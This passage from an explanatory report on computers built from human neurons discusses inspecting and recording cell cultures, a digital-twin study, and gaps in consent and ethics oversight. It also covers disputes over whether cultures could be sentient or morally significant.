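An inspector could try to measure how often a culture gives a certain response. Getting within 5 percentage points of the true rate can take nearly 400 repeats, or about 40 to 80 minutes at the pace of the food search. In the flash-counting experiment by Kim and colleagues, responses had become much harder to tell apart after one to two hours. The culture might therefore change during the test, perhaps because of it, and the measured rate would then be an average over those changes.

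Zhou and colleagues dealt with randomness by running the same settings on several cultures and combining the scores. This is a sensible way to compare settings, but the combined scores can't be used to certify any one culture.

### Digital twins of organoids

A sufficiently accurate computer model of a particular culture, known as a digital twin, would avoid many of these problems, because inspectors could save and rerun the model instead. *Multi-Objective Optimisation with Oscillatory Dynamics in Spontaneous and Decision Spiking Neural Networks* (Sethi, Faraz and Wong-Lin, 2026) took a first step towards a digital twin of an organoid, using recordings from FinalSpark's Neuroplatform.

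The data covered 13 neurons over five days. Six fired too rarely to be useful, so the researchers simulated the other seven, using five neurons that excite their neighbours and two that inhibit them. They averaged the activity of all seven cells in the first hour of recordings. A genetic algorithm then searched for suitable connection settings over 25 generations, combining the best candidates and making small random changes.

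| | Organoid | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spikes per second per neuron | 0.09 | 0.14 | 56% too high |
| Strongest rhythm, cycles per second | 0.195 | 0.153 | 22% too low |

Sethi and colleagues call both results very close to their targets, which overstates the match for the firing rate. Even a perfect match would prove little, because the algorithm could adjust three settings to reach two averages, and many different networks could produce those same averages. The study doesn't compare individual neurons with their simulated versions or test the model on the remaining days of data.

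The model also covers only spontaneous activity, so an inspector can't use it to predict how the organoid would respond to an input. Seven neurons are less than 0.1 per cent of the cells in a 10,000-neuron organoid.

FinalSpark's *Digital twins of brain organoids* (2026) calls the work an important step towards digital twins. That is fair as long as the emphasis is on "towards", since Sethi and colleagues leave organoid computing for later research. A useful twin would also have to be refitted to new recordings repeatedly as the organoid changes.

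According to Hogan and colleagues, Cortical Labs' simulator follows the same timing and ordering rules as a real CL1 and gives repeatable results. An inspector could use it to check a customer's program, but it doesn't model any particular culture.

### Recording and disconnecting a culture

All input to and output from a CL1's cell culture passes through ordinary electronics. The encoder and decoder that connect the cells to a task are software, so an inspector can save and rerun both and has to treat only the cells as a black box.

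The machine can keep detailed records of what goes in and out. Hogan and colleagues describe a single command that starts recording every spike, every pulse and the raw voltage on all 64 electrodes, sampled 25,000 times a second. The file also contains timestamps, the machine's identity and the software version. At two bytes per sample, the raw voltages come to about 276 gigabytes a day, or 50 terabytes over a culture's six-month life. Spikes and pulses alone would take far less space.

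An inspector could feed the recorded spikes back into the decoder and check that they produce the recorded actions. Replacing the spikes with noise would show whether the decoder was using them, a disputed point about the Doom experiment. But the recording can't show what the cells would have done with a different input.

Such records could easily be incomplete. The customer's program controls when recording happens and can leave out some kinds of data. Details of the task, such as the position of a ball, appear only if the program adds them, and without them the pulses are hard to interpret. In the sample file that Hogan and colleagues print, the fields for the chip and the batch of cells are blank, so the file identifies the box but not the culture inside it. One box will hold many cultures over its lifetime. Cortical Labs says all recordings are stored on the device, where an operator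 could presumably delete them.

These gaps look fixable. The machine could record by default, require an identity for each culture and send a copy of the record to someone other than the operator. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically.

*CP²N²* (2026) proposes checking a culture before a session starts. Its software verifies the culture's identity, health and calibration, and that the culture has had enough time to recover since its last use. If the culture's health or responses have drifted too far, the software refuses or reschedules the session. The researchers have tested this only with simulated cultures.

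Inputs to a neuromorphic chip don't always pass through a separate computer that could log them. Loihi 2, for example, can connect directly to an event camera. In that case, the manufacturer would have to build the logging into the device.

Disconnecting a culture is easy. A program can interrupt the pulses on any electrode, and switching off the decoder stops the spikes from controlling anything outside the box, although the cells keep firing. A stolen digital model can run on any suitable computer, but nobody can steal a trained culture over the internet, because a thief would have no more access to its synapses than an inspector does.

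The decision to disconnect may have to be automatic. A person could supervise the food search, where each move takes several seconds, but at the CL1's fastest setting a program has only about 33 microseconds to react to each new reading. Any safety check that runs in that time has to be very simple, such as a limit on how strongly the program can stimulate the cells or how far a robot arm can move.

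## What oversight applies to computers made of human cells?

Existing rules deal mainly with how scientists obtain human cells, and few still apply once the cells are growing on a chip. The main international guidelines exempt lab-grown brain tissue from specialised ethics review, and their rules on review and consent don't mention renting the tissue out as a computer. Most experts think today's cultures are too simple to feel anything, but several groups want closer monitoring before that changes.

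### Consent and ethics review

Human neurons used for computing usually start as skin or blood cells, which laboratories turn into stem cells and then into neurons. Because the stem cells can multiply indefinitely, one donation can supply many laboratories for decades.

The donor's main protection is informed consent. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, checks the consent form and the plan for collecting the cells. Some American institutions also have a committee for stem cell research. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), a summary of the 2025 Asilomar Conference of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates, points out that these committees review only the projects that researchers submit to them. Nobody keeps a central record of how much of this research is done. Henry Greely, a bioethicist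 at Stanford University, said in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* that organoids are neither people nor animals, so they fall outside the review boards for human research and the committees for animal research.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that many funders and journals expect researchers to follow. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) recommends telling donors that their cells may have commercial uses, and that a cell line made from those cells could live indefinitely, match the donor genetically and be shared with other researchers for purposes that nobody can fully anticipate.

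The guidelines sort research by how much review it needs. Category 1A is exempt from specialised ethics review, researchers only have to report work in Category 1B, Category 2 needs approval, and Category 3 is prohibited. Organoids in a dish are in Category 1A. The flat layers of neurons in a CL1 seem to belong there too, because the category includes turning stem cells into particular types of tissue by routine methods. The Asilomar report describes organoid work as subject to reporting, but that requirement applies to Category 1B.

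The ISSCR justifies the exemption by saying there is no biological evidence "at this time" that brain organoids are conscious or feel pain. It tells researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. It wrote this guidance in 2021, before the Pong paper appeared in a journal. Its August 2025 revision changed only the parts on embryo models, according to ISSCR (2025).

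The guidelines' rules on review, research categories and consent don't mention computing or remote access. They let researchers buy a cell line from a vendor for stem cell research if the vendor has respected the donor's original consent. But a customer who rents neurons to run a program isn't obviously doing stem cell research. The guidelines also depend largely on funders and journals for enforcement, and a company that earns its money from customers may not need either one.

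British law leaves a similar gap. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, explains that the Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material grown from human cells outside the body. Parliament passed the Act after scandals over hospitals keeping organs, when it had no reason to consider organoids. No regulator is clearly responsible for them now, though the Health Research Authority's remit includes organoid research that involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026).

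The Council considers new legislation premature and recommends practical guidance instead. BNA (2026) reports that researchers, funders and professional bodies agreed in July to form an alliance to write it. The guidance could still leave out the CL1, because the Council defines neural organoids as three-dimensional and a CL1 culture is a thin layer. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds of culture differ only by degree, and that suitable treatment can make the electrical activity of flat cultures more complex too. If they are right, it would be odd for the guidance to cover only organoids.

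### The dispute over "sentience"

The 2022 Pong paper by Kagan and colleagues had "exhibit sentience" in its title. They proposed that the cultures met a formal definition of sentience, being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A system can meet this definition without feeling anything.

Thirty researchers disputed the paper's key claim, that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. Their reply in the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), also defended scientists' negative reaction to the paper.

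The Pong team answered with Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied overselling the work and said they had meant the word to be "deflationary", as part of a technical vocabulary. In the literature on the free energy principle, for example, "surprise" is a number that depends on an event's probability *p*:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

A pattern of pulses with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits, a measure of improbability that doesn't depend on anyone feeling startled. The team admitted that they had left out some earlier research and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

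The definition is clear, but so broad that it would arguably cover a Loihi 2 chip learning to recognise objects on video, which few people would call sentient. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word "sentience" in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some people use it to mean only responsiveness and others use it for experiences that feel good or bad. Only the second meaning is a reason to worry about the cells, and a reader who sees only the title will probably assume that meaning.

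The reply also cites *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* (Pereira, Garcia and Muotri, 2023) as research that found the team's definitions useful. But that paper defines sentience as the capacity to perceive stimuli and form a feeling that guides the response, which is a stronger claim than the Pong paper's.

Complaints about exaggeration continue. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who works on organoids, told Zimmer (2025) that publicity from organoid-computing start-ups "has gone way ahead of what's been done".

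### A measurable condition for agency

Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, has since worked with ethicists and physicists on a different term, agency. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose that any agent must process information in a way that changes as a result of its own activity. They present this as a requirement for agency and don't define the term.

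They sort systems into three classes. The table shows a simple example of each, receiving an input of 1 three times.

| Class | Example rule | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| I: no memory | Double the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| II: memory, fixed rule | Add half the previous output to the input | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| III: the rule changes | Multiply by a gain that starts at 2, then lower the gain by a tenth of the output | 2, 1.8, 1.62 |

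In general, a Class III system follows two equations:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

The rule *T* turns the input *I* into the output *R*, with random noise *ε*. A second rule, *G*, then uses that output to change *T* before the next input. In the table, *T* is the multiplication and *G* is the lowering of the gain.

To look for this, Kagan and colleagues feed a system a repeating wave and plot its output against its input. They tried the method on three simulated devices. A switch with no memory produced fixed lines, an ordinary memristor produced a loop that retraced itself, and a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity produced a loop that slowly drifted.

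If Kagan and colleagues are right that the condition is necessary for agency, a system that fails the test can't be an agent. They accept that meeting the condition isn't sufficient, and their third device passes although it is only a few equations. They also think a system needs conscious agency, not just agency, to have moral status. The paper doesn't test a neural culture.

The distinction between Class II and Class III is also unclear. A memristor outputs a current, which changes the memristor's resistance. The device belongs in Class II if we call the resistance a memory, and in Class III if we call it part of the rule. Kagan and colleagues choose Class II because the equations and their constants stay fixed, but those of their Class III device stay fixed too.

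Drift in a loop could also be misleading, because the response of a culture that is slowly drying out would drift even if its own output did not cause the change.

### Could a culture matter morally?

The most common view is that present cultures are too simple to be conscious. The ISSCR, the Nuffield Council and the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which produced the paper by Ishida and colleagues, all hold this view, as does Greely, who said in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that organoids aren't brains and "don't have the right architecture". Ishida and colleagues describe fears of imminent consciousness, or of organoids that copy a donor's personality, as "ethical red herrings". One of the paper's lead authors, Kagan, works at Cortical Labs, which has a stake in that conclusion, but many people without one agree.

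The Asilomar report gives two main reasons to doubt that organoids are conscious. First, they lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Second, unless researchers transplant them into an animal, they have no senses, no way to act on the world and no body to regulate. The first reason still applies to a culture that plays a game, but the second is weaker because electrodes give the culture crude ways to sense and act.

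Size is a less reliable guide. The largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, and scientists increasingly take seriously the idea that bees are sentient. A CL1 has about a fifth as many neurons as a bee and nothing like the organisation of a bee's brain.

Others want precautions now. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) argues that the Pong system's design may risk creating artificial suffering if its makers are right that the cells act to avoid unpredictable input. HYBRIDA, an EU-funded project on organoid ethics, recommends special review for complex neural organoids in which consciousness or suffering may emerge. Participants at Asilomar suggested setting levels of size, complexity or function that would trigger a mandatory review.

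The Nuffield Council thinks organoids aren't sentient now but still wants regular monitoring. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak (2026, *Biocomputing*) that the experiments are still very far from anything that should concern ethicists, yet an ethicist attends all of his laboratory meetings.

A third group thinks the answer depends on how a culture is built. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid* applies integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system combines information into a whole, and concludes that the Pong cultures showed signs of consciousness. This conclusion depends on the theory, which many neuroscientists dispute. The paper also calls the Pong experiment the first biological Turing machine, although nothing in it read or wrote symbols on a tape. Pereira, Garcia and Muotri think the structure of organoids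 makes sentience probable once they receive enough patterned input, but they mean only a potential for consciousness.

The alternative is to look for signs of feeling. Emily Jackson, who chaired the Nuffield working group, writes in Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* that the new guidance should define sentience and list features that may indicate it. Ishida and colleagues would pay particular attention to organoids that imitate the brain's reward pathways, which they consider necessary for suffering. Behaviour alone won't show whether a culture dislikes the random pulses it learns to avoid, because a short program could learn to avoid them too.

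### One donor, one rented computer

Suppose a woman gives blood for research and signs a broad consent form that mentions commercial uses. A laboratory turns some of her cells into a stem cell line, and a vendor sells the line to a company. The company grows neurons from it and rents them over the internet to a customer abroad. The customer uses the neurons to help rank job applicants.

| Step | Who approves it | What they check |
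|---|---|---|
| Taking the blood | The donor and an ethics committee | Consent and the plan for collecting cells |
| Making the cell line | Ordinary laboratory committees | Laboratory rules and the origin of the cells |
| Selling the line | The vendor | Whether the sale fits the original consent |
| Growing neurons on a chip | Ordinary laboratory committees, if the company has them | Laboratory rules |
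| Renting out the culture | The company | Its own terms of service |
| Ranking applicants | The customer, under any AI law that applies | Effects on the applicants |

A donor who agreed to commercial uses of her cells may have been thinking of medicines. The Asilomar report notes that some donors might object to computing, for example because they oppose "human-machine hybrids", and participants did not agree on how specific the consent should be. Ishida and colleagues list several options, including dynamic consent, in which donors can update their choices as new uses arise. Adding a separate box for computing to the consent form would be simpler, but it wouldn't help people whose cells are already in banks.

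If a donor withdraws consent for the use of her cells, the vendor could stop selling the cell line made from them. Ishida and colleagues leave open whether donors should share in the profits, and whether a donor should also be able to withdraw tissue that others have already grown from the line. Destroying a rented culture would also destroy whatever it had learned.

If a computer made of human cells were used to rank job applicants, rules on human tissue would not protect the applicants. If the EU AI Act applied, its rules for high-risk systems would protect them, but the Act has no rules about the donor's consent or the treatment of the cells.

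Neither set of rules limits how strongly or how long a customer may stimulate the cells, or makes anyone responsible for noticing signs of feeling. The ISSCR asks researchers to stay alert, but a remote customer may know nothing about neuroscience. FinalSpark has connected its organoids to a language model that can run experiments, so some may run with no person watching. It is also unclear whose rules apply when the donor, the company and the customer are in three different countries.

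The rental company could deal with some of this by capping stimulation, refusing certain uses and linking each culture to the donor's consent. A company could use the batch field in the CL1's recording files to trace a culture to its consent form. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, according to Spichak, but they do so voluntarily.
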